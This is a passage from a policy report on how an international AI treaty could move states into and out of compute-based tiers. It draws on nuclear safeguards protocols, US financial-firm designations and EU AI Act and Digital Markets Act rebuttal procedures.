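| Uniform, 4 months | month 18.5 | 1.7 million |
| Uniform, 12 months | month 26.5 | 3.1 million |

A "safety" duty can also be "costly". Visits are a light burden, but a pause on larger training runs could make State M's leading developer lose its place in the market, and the government would call it the heaviest duty. The pause is still worth having early, because it is the only one of these duties that stops a rush. It would be easier to accept with a fixed end date, after which the treaty's ordinary limits on training replace it.

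A state also can't carry out immediate duties unless it already has the legal authority to do so. The treaty could require every Tier 2 state to pass the necessary law when it enters Tier 2, but this would be years before most would use it, and some would resent legislating for a tier they might never reach. It is more reasonable to ask this of a state like State M, which is a year away from the threshold.

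Separate start dates also reduce the need for averaging. The first certified reading above a million could provisionally start the visits, notices and pause, and a second reading a quarter later could confirm the classification and start the clock for the costlier duties. A state that was briefly storing someone else's chips would have inspectors for about three months and then return to its old duties. This would be a nuisance, and the pause might be expensive for a developer with a large run ready to start, but waiting for the second reading would let State M grow for another quarter before anyone visits.

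## Triggers based on computing power under construction or on order

Even with a short grace period, State M's new duties would start months after its new chips begin running. A forward-looking trigger avoids this delay by counting capacity under construction or on order as well as capacity in use. State M could then pass its laws and agree on inspection procedures during construction, and the duties would take effect the day the site opens.

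Certification takes two and a half months and the grace period lasts four, so the whole process takes six and a half months from the day State M reports the event. The event must therefore occur at least that long before switch-on. Outsiders should also be able to check it, and most projects that reach it should go on to open.

### From planning permit to switch-on

The table covers a large new site. Its warning times for permits, power connections and chip orders are rough estimates, and the chances of cancellation are assumptions for State M's example rather than measured rates.

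| Event | Warning before switch-on | Visibility to outsiders | Chance of later cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning permit | 1.5 to 4 years | good where authorities publish permits | 60% |
| Power connection agreement | 1 to 4 years | partial | 45% |
| Chip order | 6 months to 2 years | poor, because contracts are private | 30% |
| Groundbreaking | 1 to 3.6 years | good | 25% |
| Finished roof | 5 months | good | 10% |
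| Chip delivery | 3 months | partial, through customs records | 2% |
| Switch-on | none | good for large sites | none |

Groundbreaking has the best published timings. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the gigawatt-scale sites Epoch AI tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the largest sites take under two years to go from empty land to operation. Finke's figure of 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site is at the short end of these estimates.

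Finke's other figure, about four months for the fastest completed facility, is a bigger problem for a treaty. It probably refers to Colossus, the data centre that xAI built in Memphis. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes the company as saying it was told the job would take 24 months and finished it in 122 days. xAI used a former Electrolux factory, so there was no land clearing for a satellite to detect. If State M did the same, a process that began with the first work on site would end two and a half months after the data centre was switched on. Starting inspections as soon as the body certifies the project would help, because inspectors would arrive about six weeks before the chips were running. The rule should also treat the conversion of an existing building as groundbreaking.

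Finke warns that build times could shorten further, especially for smaller sites, but chip orders may take longer to fill. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes lengthy negotiations and deliveries for orders of tens of thousands of chips, and predicts that lead times will grow with the size of the project. A chip order would therefore give useful warning of a fast conversion, but only if the buyer or the chip maker had to report it.

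A trigger tied to the last stages of construction or purchasing would come too late. Epoch AI assumes that a data center first operates 150 days after its roof is finished, to allow for installing racks and connecting the network, and estimates a later date if cooling or power equipment is still missing. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes about three months between the sale of chips and their use.

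Permits can show a site's size before anyone builds it. Data centres usually have diesel backup generators, which need an air-quality permit in the United States. The generators' combined capacity is often close to the site's peak demand. However, Epoch AI notes that the publication of permits varies by local government and by country, so State M might publish none.

### The small quantities protocol

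Nuclear inspections already have a forward-looking trigger. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, the reports and inspections through which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Many of these states have hardly any nuclear material, and since 1974 they have been able to conclude a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of their safeguards duties.

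UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, lists the quantity limits in *Harmonizing the minimum nuclear non-proliferation commitments of States in the Middle East* (2025). They include 10 tonnes of natural uranium, 20 tonnes of thorium and 1 kilogram of "special fissionable material", meaning plutonium and enriched uranium. The last limit uses a conversion much like H100-equivalents. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as its weight times its enrichment, and uranium below 20% counts as five times its weight times the square of its enrichment. Ten kilograms enriched to 4% therefore count as 80 grams.

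Under the 1974 text, a state lost the exemption when it exceeded these limits or put nuclear material in a facility. The exemption also freed the state from submitting an initial report on nuclear material and from all inspections. *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* (Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, 2022) explains that the IAEA therefore could not verify that a state qualified. It granted the protocol unless it had information to the contrary.

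In 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors concluded that this was a weakness in the system. According to UNIDIR, the agency would have preferred to abolish the protocols and treat all states alike, but the board chose to revise them. Under the revised wording, published in the IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006), the exemption lasts until the state exceeds the quantity limits or "has taken the decision to construct or authorize construction of a facility". The state must notify the IAEA as soon as it makes that decision. It must also submit an initial report, and the IAEA may carry out some inspections while the exemption lasts.

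Much of this wording would suit an AI treaty. It combines a limit on existing stock with a trigger based on plans, and either is enough on its own. The word "authorize" covers private builders, which matters because companies build most data centres. The early notice is also meant to give the state and the IAEA time to agree on detailed inspection procedures.

Saudi Arabia shows the difference between the two versions. In 2005 it became the last IAEA member to conclude a protocol on the old terms. In November 2018 it announced that it had started building its first reactor, a 100-kilowatt research reactor. *Safeguards for Saudi Arabia* (Hibbs, 2018) notes that the revised protocol would have stopped applying once the kingdom decided to build, whereas the old one could stay in effect until nuclear material entered the reactor. The government still had to give the IAEA the reactor's design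 and 180 days' notice before loading fuel, but it did not have to accept inspections.

The reactor was nearly complete and the exemption was still in force when the Saudi energy minister announced that the kingdom would give up the protocol, according to The Algemeiner's *Saudi Arabia Says It Plans Tougher IAEA Checks on Its Nuclear Activities*. A year later, the government was still finalising the arrangements, according to VOA. The change came in late 2024, six years after the groundbreaking. A research reactor of that size is a minor risk, but State M could build several data centres in six years.

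States have been slow to adopt the revised text because each has to accept it separately. In April 2022, 26 of the 96 states with protocols still had the old text. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 13 states with the old text in June 2025 and 86 with the revised one. The IAEA no longer draws conclusions about whether those 13 are complying. The parties to an AI treaty should include a forward-looking trigger from the start, because the states that plan to build have the most reason to refuse one later.

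The revised trigger also has a weakness, because the IAEA depends on the government to report its decision to build, and a ministry can keep that decision to itself for months. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bolivia all gave up their protocols voluntarily, so their cases show little about how the trigger would work against a government that kept its plans secret. A better trigger for an AI treaty would be an event that leaves physical traces or signed documents.

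### Forecasting duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts a similar duty on developers, who have two weeks to notify the European Commission once "it becomes known" that a model will meet the test for the stricter class.

State M's developer used 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days, so at a steady rate it passed its treaty's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP on day 59. If notice were not due until two weeks after that, it could arrive on day 73, when most of the training was done. A developer that has to reserve 50,000 chips for 100 days knows the size of the run before it begins, so a duty based on knowledge would normally produce a notice before day 1.

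It is difficult to prove what a developer knew, because a company can always describe its plan as provisional. The Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission classify a model itself if it learns of one that nobody reported. A treaty could instead use documents to trigger the duty to notify. State M would have two weeks to notify the certifying body once its permits, power agreements and chip contracts together would bring it to a million H100-equivalents.

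Developers that sign the EU's voluntary 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice define tiers of risk for their models and estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier they have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and developers must explain their assumptions.

State M could submit a similar forecast every quarter, such as "between month 10 and month 15", with a list of the sites it is based on. The forecast shouldn't move State M up a tier by itself, because the government would then have an incentive to predict a late date. It would still help the inspectorate plan its staffing, and it would be useful evidence later, since omitting a site with a signed power agreement would be hard to explain as an honest mistake.

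### State M's new site

Suppose State M's existing stock stays at 400,000 H100-equivalents during the first year, and all its growth comes from one new site of 600,000. Construction starts today and the site opens in month 12, matching the fastest schedule planned for a gigawatt-scale site. The certifying body could count the site in full, weight it by its chance of completion, or wait for delivery.

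| Event | Month | Chance that the site opens | Counted in full | Weighted by that chance | Counted at delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning permit | −6 | 40% | 1,000,000 | 640,000 | 400,000 |
| Groundbreaking | 0 | 75% | 1,000,000 | 850,000 | 400,000 |
| Finished roof | 7 | 90% | 1,000,000 | 940,000 | 400,000 |
| Chip delivery | 9 | 98% | 1,000,000 | 988,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Switch-on | 12 | 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

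If the body counts the site in full from groundbreaking, State M completes the process in the middle of month 6, more than five months before switch-on. If it counts the chips at delivery, the duties bind in month 15.5, three and a half months after switch-on. In those three and a half months, State M could complete about seven training runs the size of Grok 4's if all the chips are connected.

Weighting gives the latest date of all here, even though it looks like the natural compromise. The weighted total is an average of State M's two possible outcomes, 400,000 and a million, so it doesn't reach a million until the site opens, and the duties would bind in month 18.5.

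Weighting works much better for many small projects than for one large one. Suppose a state has the same existing stock as State M and ten separate sites of 100,000, each with a 75% chance of opening. Its weighted total is 1.15 million, and if the projects succeed or fail independently, its chance of reaching a million is 92%. When State M breaks ground, its chance of reaching a million is also high, at 75%, but its weighted total is only 850,000. Weighting would also require governments to agree on a percentage for every stage of every project.

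A better test is whether the state will probably reach the threshold. If the probability is 75%, starting the process is the better choice unless a false start is more than three times as bad as a late one. A false start would waste some of State M's legislative work and staff time, whereas a late one would leave a million H100-equivalents without inspectors. The best trigger is probably the start of construction at a site that already has a power agreement. The site's full planned computing power would count toward the threshold, and the new duties would take effect when the site is switched on.

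A single data centre can now move a state up a tier. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, faster than State M's total computing stock has grown. A trigger that counts chips only once they are running will therefore miss the threshold by more each year.

### Double counting, cancelled projects and prestige announcements

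Chip orders are easy to count more than once. A cloud company might order the chips for State M's site through a server maker and rent them to a developer. If all three reported the same 600,000 H100-equivalents and the body added up the reports, it would get 1.8 million. A buyer worried about shortages might also place the same order with two suppliers and cancel one later.

Counting by site avoids most of this. An order would count only once it had a destination, and never for more than the site's power connection could support. A 300-megawatt connection, for example, supports about 190,000 to 270,000 H100-equivalents at 1.1 to 1.6 kilowatts each. The body would need to update the power figure per chip as chips become more efficient. Buildings that share a substation should count as one site, or a company could split a large project into parts that each stay below the trigger.

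State M would have to declare the planned capacity, because outside estimates are too rough to decide a case this close. Epoch AI thinks its estimates of a site's power for computing equipment are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80% of the time. Errors of up to that size could put the estimate for State M's site anywhere from 430,000 to 840,000 H100-equivalents, and the estimate for its total anywhere from 830,000 to 1.24 million.

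Cancelling before switch-on is simple because the heavier duties have not yet begun. State M would show that it had ended the construction contracts and given up the power connection, and the body would drop the site from the count. The revised small quantities protocol has no provision for a state that decides to build and then cancels. Hibbs thought that Saudi Arabia's old protocol could in theory have taken effect again if the kingdom closed its nuclear facilities and removed the fuel.

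Pauses are harder to handle. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin in January 2025, and Epoch AI took this as a sign of delay rather than cancellation. If paused sites stopped counting, State M could finish the roof, halt work until scrutiny faded, and then install the chips in about five months, less time than the treaty's procedure takes. A site that has a roof should therefore keep counting during a pause. If it has no roof yet, the body could stop counting it after six months without work and start again when construction resumes.

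Announcements alone should never count. The 5 gigawatts planned in the United Arab Emirates would power roughly 3 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. That is several times the Tier 3 threshold, so counting the announcement would put the country in Tier 3 before most of the chips exist. Epoch AI includes a planned site in its database only if construction has started and the site has a significant chance of completion. A government could still cheaply clear a field for show, but a power agreement for hundreds of megawatts is harder to fake.

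The rule could also lead governments and companies near the threshold to disclose less about their plans. Epoch AI finds many sites through company announcements and news reports, and its database covers an estimated 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity. If the announcements stopped, the certifying body would lose one of its main outside checks on what states declare.

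## When a state may move down a tier

A state that cancels a data centre before switching it on stays in its current tier. If a state's computing power falls after the heavier duties have begun, the treaty needs a rule for reverse graduation. The strictest option is a ratchet, under which states can move up a tier but never down. A reversible rule lets a state return to Tier 2 once it no longer meets the conditions for Tier 3.

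### The case for a ratchet

The argument for a ratchet is that a state keeps its knowledge and trained models after its chips are gone, that it can quickly rebuild its chip stock, and that wrongly moving a state down a tier does more harm than wrongly keeping it where it is.

The first premise is true. At 16 bits per parameter, State M's trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, so no inspector could confirm that every copy was gone. But running many copies takes many chips, and an old model soon stops giving its owner an advantage. Any government can already download Kimi K3, which scores higher than State M's best model. The weights are therefore worth guarding while the model is better than any that can be downloaded, but a surviving copy is a poor reason to inspect empty buildings.

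A state's largest training run and best score never fall, so without an exit rule these two indicators would unintentionally allow a state to move up a tier but not down. The treaty could stop counting a run or score towards a state's tier if the state has not produced a comparable new one for, say, three years.

Better algorithms strengthen the first premise. If State M's stock halved over two years while the compute needed for a given ability fell tenfold each year, the remaining stock could do 50 times as much as the full stock could at the start. State M should therefore move down only if it falls below the current threshold, which the parties may have lowered, rather than the one at which it entered.

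How quickly a state can rebuild depends on what it keeps. If State M sold its chips but kept the halls and their power connections, it would need only new chips to return. Those could be running about three months after it bought them, three and a half months before the treaty's ordinary procedure imposed any duties. A faster route back into Tier 3 would fix this delay without a ratchet.

Chips also wear out or become too expensive to run, so a stock can fall without any policy choice. Suppose each chip works for exactly five years, and State M stops buying when it has a million H100-equivalents, after doubling its stock every nine months. Most of its chips are new, so the share still working after *t* months is

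share = (1 − e^(−*k*(60 − *t*))) / (1 − e^(−60*k*)), with *k* = 0.077 per month.

The stock falls to 900,000 after 31 months, to 500,000 after 51 months, and to zero after 60 months. Under a ratchet, State M would still be in Tier 3.

The third premise is plausible, and Scher and colleagues rely on a similar asymmetry when they argue for low training limits. If a wrongful release is 19 times as bad as a wrongful hold, the certifying body should be 95% sure before it releases a state. That standard requires strong evidence, but it is a ratchet only if no evidence could meet it. The harm from a wrongful hold also grows every year, whereas a wrongful release can be reversed under the treaty if inspectors notice in time.

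### The case for letting states move down

The basic argument for letting a state move down a tier is that its duties should match what it can do now. This is convincing for inspections, since each visit to a data center that no longer holds chips takes an inspector away from one that does. It is less convincing for the protection of model weights, because a state still has the weights after its computing capacity falls.

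A state also needs a reason to reduce its capacity. With a ratchet, State M would gain nothing under the treaty by cutting its capacity from 1.05 million H100-equivalents to 850,000. The prospect of moving down a tier is probably a weak incentive, since few governments would give up valuable chips just to be rid of inspectors. It could still matter when a government decides whether to replace old chips or host another foreign data centre.

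A permanent burden may also deter states from joining. Finke expects governments to prefer agreements with a plausible way out, because their views of AI's risks and benefits could change quickly. He also thinks a treaty that leaves them too little freedom is more likely to be broken. Under a ratchet, a state can reduce its burden only by leaving the treaty. Finke's withdrawal clause requires only four months' notice, and a state that used it would end its declarations as well as its inspections.

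Scher and colleagues suggest attracting reluctant states with benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure. These benefits could make up for a ratchet, but providing them would burden the other parties. An exit rule burdens those parties very little while almost every state's stock is growing.

### Four reasons for a fall

Suppose State M has 1,008,000 H100-equivalents. It could fall below its tier's threshold because its certified total drops by 200,000, or because a relative threshold rises above its unchanged total. How the treaty should treat State M depends on the cause.

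| Reason | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Real reduction | State M scraps 200,000 H100-equivalents | Release after a test period |
| Relocation | Its companies move them to a neighbour and keep using them | No release |
| The frontier moved ahead | Its stock is unchanged, but other states grew | No release from safety duties |
| Correction | The certifying body had counted them twice | Release after one confirming reading |

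A count by territory falls whether a state gives up chips or moves them abroad. The treaty could therefore keep counting chips that leave State M after its graduation for as long as State M's companies own or rent them. State M's total would stay at 1,008,000 H100-equivalents if those companies moved 200,000 abroad, but it would fall to 808,000 if foreign owners moved the same number for their own customers. The rule has to cover rented chips because a company could otherwise sell its chips to a foreign partner and rent them back. Rental records are the weakest data on computing power, so the state that wants to move down a tier should have to supply them. The treaty should also keep counting chips sent to a country outside it, since inspectors can't follow them there.

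Even after the frontier moves ahead, State M can do everything it could before, so it should keep its inspectors. But if the parties raise the threshold because they now consider that level of computing power safe, every state below the new threshold should move down at once.

A correction applies to a state that was placed in Tier 3 by mistake, so it requires no dismantling or long test period. Because it requires so little, it is also the most tempting route for a state with influential allies, as the American experience with large financial firms suggests.

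### How American regulators released financial firms

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a body of senior regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. FSOC can designate a large non-bank financial firm for Federal Reserve supervision if the firm's distress could threaten US financial stability. In 2013 it designated the insurers AIG and Prudential and General Electric's finance arm, GE Capital. It designated the insurer MetLife in 2014.

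The law requires FSOC to review each designation at least once a year but sets no numerical exit level. FSOC removes a firm's designation if two-thirds of its serving voting members, including the chair, find that the firm no longer meets the legal standard.

| Firm | Total assets since 2012 | Debt since 2012 | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | down more than 50% | short-term funding down 86% | June 2016, unanimous |
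| AIG | down 9% | total debt down 58% | 2017, six votes to three |
| Prudential | up 17% | long-term debt down 31% | October 2018, unanimous |

MetLife took a different route. It won a court case against its designation, and the government later dropped its appeal.

FSOC considered more than the size of GE Capital's balance sheet before releasing the firm. *Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Rescission of Its Determination* (2016) examines whether the firm's distress could still spread through losses to its lenders, forced sales of its assets or the loss of a service that others relied on. GE Capital had sold about $272 billion of assets and left American consumer lending. It had been the largest issuer of commercial paper, a form of short-term company debt, but had cut the amount outstanding from $43 billion to $5 billion. Cash and other easily sold assets had risen from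 10% of its total assets to 29%. The firm asked for its release on 31 March 2016, and FSOC agreed within three months.

Some of GE Capital's risk had only moved to its parent company, which took over or guaranteed most of its debt. A $42 billion credit line from the parent also replaced GE Capital's credit lines with 54 financial institutions. The parent had its own lines with 44 institutions, so FSOC accepted that lenders were still indirectly exposed. Under an AI treaty, risk could likewise move rather than fall if State M's companies passed their chips to a foreign parent.

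AIG's case was more mixed. FSOC's decision to release the company, explained in its *Notice and Explanation of the Basis*, relied partly on AIG's smaller debts and partly on a new analysis of how many customers would cash in their policies in a crisis. Six of the ten voting members supported release and one recused himself, so the vote reached two-thirds only if the recused member was left out of the count. Tracy (2017), in *Regulators Disagreed Sharply on Freeing AIG of Federal Oversight*, reports that one opponent, Mel Watt, thought the vote fell short of the legal requirement, but the chair ruled it sufficient and a majority backed the ruling. If an AI treaty moved states up automatically but moved them down by vote, rivals could have the same argument with much more at stake.

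Prudential had grown to $832 billion in assets, according to FSOC's 2018 notice, which has the same title as the one for AIG. FSOC acknowledged in the notice that parts of Prudential's business had not changed materially. It pointed to lower leverage and assets that were easier to sell, but its decision depended heavily on new estimates of customer withdrawals. In *The Last SIFI* (the initials stand for "systemically important financial institution"), Kress argues that FSOC was second-guessing its original finding, although it had said that its reviews would focus on changes in the firm or its markets. Kress adds that one estimate used withdrawals from AIG in 2008, when an $85 billion government rescue had protected the company from a rush of withdrawals.

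Kress is persuasive about the procedure, but regulators who find a mistake in their first analysis should be able to correct it. An AI treaty should handle corrections separately from reductions and publish the evidence for each. Corrections should be limited to errors in the data or in how the body applied the counting method. A new opinion about the danger of a million H100-equivalents is a reason to change the threshold for every state, not to release one state.

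The cases are modest evidence that the prospect of release makes firms shrink. Kress writes that the other three firms sold businesses to escape their designations. But GE Capital did not mention the designation among its four reasons for selling, which included favourable market conditions and a better fit with its parent's industrial businesses. When release depends on who sits on the council, a firm can lose less money by waiting than by shrinking. Prudential put the cost of designation at $135 million a year and still grew, and Kress writes that it was waiting for a friendlier government.

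Re-designating a firm has been even less certain than releasing one. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight (2026) found that FSOC's designations committee had not met in the five years under review, although its charter requires quarterly meetings. FSOC explained that no company had come up for designation. If a released firm became dangerous again, its re-designation would depend on FSOC starting up the designation process.

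### Designs between a ratchet and free exit

The simplest intermediate design is to make the test for exit longer than the test for entry. Two consecutive quarterly readings below 900,000 would rule out most measurement errors. Requiring four, as American bank rules do, would also test whether the reduction lasts.

A treaty can also require proof of where the chips went. Inspectors could watch State M destroy them, or match their serial numbers to a registered site in another member state. If State M emptied a hall, it would have to give up the hall's power connection, or the hall would still count at its full capacity. The nearest precedent is START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear forces under detailed verification.

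Partial release would end some duties and keep others. For example, State M's limits on training could end while inspectors kept visiting, less often, for another two years. The drawback is that State M, with 800,000 H100-equivalents, could match Grok 4's training compute in about 18 days, although so could any Tier 2 state of that size.

The last design would let a released state be returned to Tier 3 quickly. The state would keep its inspection laws in force, and its Tier 3 duties would resume without a new grace period after one reading above the entry level or a delivery of chips that would put it above that level.

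A state might also avoid graduation by reducing its chip stock before graduation takes effect. FSOC proposed a similar option for firms in March 2026 and was still working on the final version in July (FSOC, 2026). Firms would generally have 180 days to resolve the risk before designation (Orrick, 2026). State M's stock would grow by about 60% in 180 days, so a treaty should offer this option only to a state that immediately stops installing chips.

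Finke's four criteria for relaxing an AI agreement help compare these designs. A condition is accurate if it reflects the true level of risk, and verifiable if everyone can tell whether it has been met. It preserves sovereignty if it leaves a state free to change course, and it has precedent if similar conditions have succeeded in earlier agreements. The grades in the table are this report's rough judgements, not Finke's.

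| Design | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratchet | low once a state has shrunk | high | low | medium |
| Longer test for exit | medium | high | medium | high, in bank rules |
| Verified dismantling or transfer | high | medium | medium | medium |
| Partial release | high | high while visits continue | medium | low |
| Quick return | high | high | medium | low |

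Finke's criteria are meant for relaxing a whole agreement. The option closest to a ratchet is an agreement with no relaxation condition, which gets a medium grade for accuracy. Releasing one state is easier in one respect, because the parties need to know only whether that state still has the capacity, not whether the world is ready for more powerful AI. But it is harder politically, because rivals may want to keep a particular state in Tier 3, whereas everyone gains some freedom when a general limit rises. Finke's concern that some parties might work to keep restrictions in place is therefore more serious here. There is also little treaty precedent, since none of the agreements Finke surveyed sets specific criteria for ending the agreement entirely.

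The designs work best together. Suppose the threshold is still a million H100-equivalents, and State M scraps 300,000 of its 1.1 million just before the month 30 reading. Its fourth low reading comes in month 39, and the body certifies it in the middle of month 41. The limits on training then end, but inspectors keep visiting for two more years. If State M restocks its data centers in month 50, the Tier 3 duties return when the chips arrive, before anyone can use the chips for a training run.

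## Challenging an automatic classification

State M can dispute its graduation on three grounds. It can argue that the figure is wrong, for example because inspectors counted 20,000 of its 1,008,000 H100-equivalents twice. It can accept the figure but argue that it overstates the state's AI capability, perhaps because most of its chips are in small data centres without the links needed to train a large model. Or it can argue that the certifying body misapplied the rule, for example by adding chips that State M's companies own abroad when only chips on State M's territory count under the treaty.

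A treaty has to allow objections to the data, since every count contains errors. It also has to allow objections to how the rule was applied, or the body applying it could change it in the process. The parties can choose whether a state above the threshold may argue that it still doesn't belong in Tier 3. They could make the threshold conclusive, or they could make it a rebuttable presumption, which puts the state in Tier 3 unless it proves it doesn't belong there. Allowing rebuttals can correct the formula's mistakes, but it also reopens the dispute that the threshold was meant to settle.

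### The EU AI Act's procedure

The AI Act lets developers rebut the classification of a model. These steps come from Article 52 and from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding:

1. The developer estimates a model's training compute before the main training run. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models.
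2. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will pass it. It reports the compute to two significant figures and explains the estimate.
3. The developer can submit arguments with the notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.
4. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments and gives reasons. Before rejecting them, it sends the developer a draft decision and lets it see the file.
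5. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the heavier duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the developer.

The burden of proof is on the developer throughout. Useful evidence includes actual or forecast benchmark results and details of the model's design and training data. Safety measures are not grounds for an exemption, because the Commission considers that the model still poses the risk they are meant to control. A treaty should copy this rule. State M should not be excused from its Tier 3 duties because it has good regulators, even though they are a reason to expect it to carry out those duties well.

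State M's developer would have a difficult case. Its run of 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 17 times the threshold, and the Commission considers how far a run exceeds the threshold. The developer could reply that its model scores 152 when the frontier is at 162. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is about as capable as Grok 4, would narrowly avoid the presumption.

The Commission can also designate a model by its own decision, using wider criteria than compute. The developer can then ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and again six months after each refusal. Article 52, as published by the European Commission, requires the request to give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. This seems to rule out arguing that the original decision was wrong, so the developer would have to make that argument in court.

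It is unclear whether anyone has used these procedures successfully. The Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of models in the stricter class. But neither the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* nor its *General FAQ* names a designated model or a developer that has rebutted the presumption, so claims elsewhere that a list came out in 2026 deserve caution. The *Guidelines* do tell developers how to file notifications and requests for reassessment. But *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an internal Commission document gave low priority to the rules on designation criteria. Enforcement is also recent. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

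### Rebuttals under the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act uses almost the same wording as Article 52 and has produced many more cases. A company that meets its thresholds for users and financial size can argue that it is, exceptionally, not a gatekeeper. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, a legal commentary, describes the varied outcomes of these arguments. In 2023 the Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its web browser outright. It rejected ByteDance's arguments in the decision that designated the company. It opened market investigations into Apple's iMessage and three Microsoft services (Bing, Edge and advertising), and designated none of the four.

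The investigation into Microsoft closed in February 2024, five months after the Commission designated ByteDance. Opera Norway, which publishes a competing browser, sued over the decision to leave out Edge. In *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-357/24* (2026), the General Court of the European Union dismissed the case on 2 September. The court agreed that Edge had few users compared with other browsers and that being preinstalled on Windows did not make up for this. It also accepted that Microsoft had less control over Edge because the browser relies on the Blink engine.

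State M could similarly argue that it does not control the quarter of the chips on its soil that foreign companies own. As with foreign training runs, this would be a fair argument against duties to test or regulate models but a poor one against inspections.

Besides the objection about its Chinese market value, ByteDance argued that many TikTok users also used other social networks, and that TikTok was a challenger whose features Meta and Alphabet were already copying. The EU's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024) rejected all three arguments. TikTok had quickly reached half the size of Facebook and of Instagram, and its users, especially young ones, spent more time on it than on other networks.

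The court found that the Commission was wrong to dismiss ByteDance's low EU turnover as irrelevant. But ByteDance still lost, because it had not shown that anything prevented it from using its wealth in Europe. State M would have the same difficulty if it argued that advertisers use most of its chips, because the same chips could train a model next month unless something physical prevented it.

The court required ByteDance to call the presumption into question "with a high degree of plausibility". On appeal, ByteDance argued that evidence raising doubts should be enough to open an investigation, and that it should have to prove its full case only during that investigation. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, heard the appeal in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe’s top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026). Courthouse News reports that ByteDance objected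 to a law written for entrenched companies being applied to a challenger. The Commission replied that TikTok's rapid growth was the reason to act early.

On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Andrea Biondi proposed in a non-binding opinion that the court dismiss the appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, explains that Biondi kept the "high degree of plausibility" standard and wanted arguments that were "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". The company must submit all its evidence with its notification. If it meets the standard, the Commission must open an investigation. The opinion addresses only part of the appeal, and the court had not ruled when Schrepel wrote on 19 October.

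The distinction in *ByteDance* between opening an investigation and winning it makes sense, but its effect depends on which duties apply during the investigation. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission decides whether to designate the service only after the investigation. If a treaty did the same, a state could gain months of lighter duties by raising a few doubts. If the stricter duties applied during the investigation, the main drawback of a low standard for opening one would be the examiners' time.

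The phrase "high degree of plausibility" also gives little guidance. Schrepel searched 1,061 judgments and found it only in the ByteDance ruling. The parties could instead write a probability into the treaty, weighing the two possible mistakes as they would for a certified figure. If wrongly releasing a state is three times as bad as wrongly holding it, the panel should be at least 75% sure before it accepts a rebuttal. The panel would still have to estimate the probability, but the parties would have agreed on how much doubt to tolerate.

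Meta objected to a user count and to how the Commission applied the law. It wanted the Commission to count only the Messenger users who did not also use Facebook. The General Court of the European Union rejected this in June 2026 and upheld Messenger's designation (*Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1078/23*). But it annulled the designation of Marketplace, Facebook's service for buying and selling goods. Meta had limited the number of listings per user at the end of July 2023, which removed the criterion the Commission used to identify business users. The Commission designated Marketplace five weeks later using data from the previous three years, and did not properly explain why the change made no difference.

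Meta's victory had little practical effect because the Commission had already lifted Marketplace's status a year earlier (Desmarais and Hajdari 2026, *EU court partially sides with Meta*). The lesson for a treaty is that the certifying body should explain how it treated any recent change the state reported. If State M shipped 50,000 chips abroad a week before the measurement, the body can still count them, but it has to explain why.

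### How MetLife won

MetLife's 2016 victory is a stronger warning to a certifying body, because the insurer won without proving that it was safe. FSOC had studied the company for 17 months, met its representatives 12 times and received more than 21,000 pages from it before designating it by nine votes to one. Collyer (2016), the judge's opinion in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, describes the court's review as narrow. A judge may not replace the regulator's judgement with her own, but can overturn a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious".

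Collyer found that FSOC had abandoned two parts of its published guidance without admitting it. FSOC had promised in the guidance to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but it considered only what would happen if MetLife were already in distress. The guidance also defined a threat as an impairment severe enough to do significant damage to the economy, but FSOC just added up how much other firms had at stake in MetLife, without subtracting $48.7 billion of collateral or estimating what those firms would lose. She also faulted FSOC for refusing to consider what designation would cost MetLife.

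A certifying body could make the same kind of mistake with a chip count. If its published method excludes chips awaiting shipment to another country, it can't include State M's just because they look suspicious. It should apply the method as written and ask the parties to change it for all states. To answer the cost argument, the parties should state in the treaty that they weighed the costs of Tier 3 when they set the threshold. Otherwise, every state that graduates will demand its own cost-benefit analysis.

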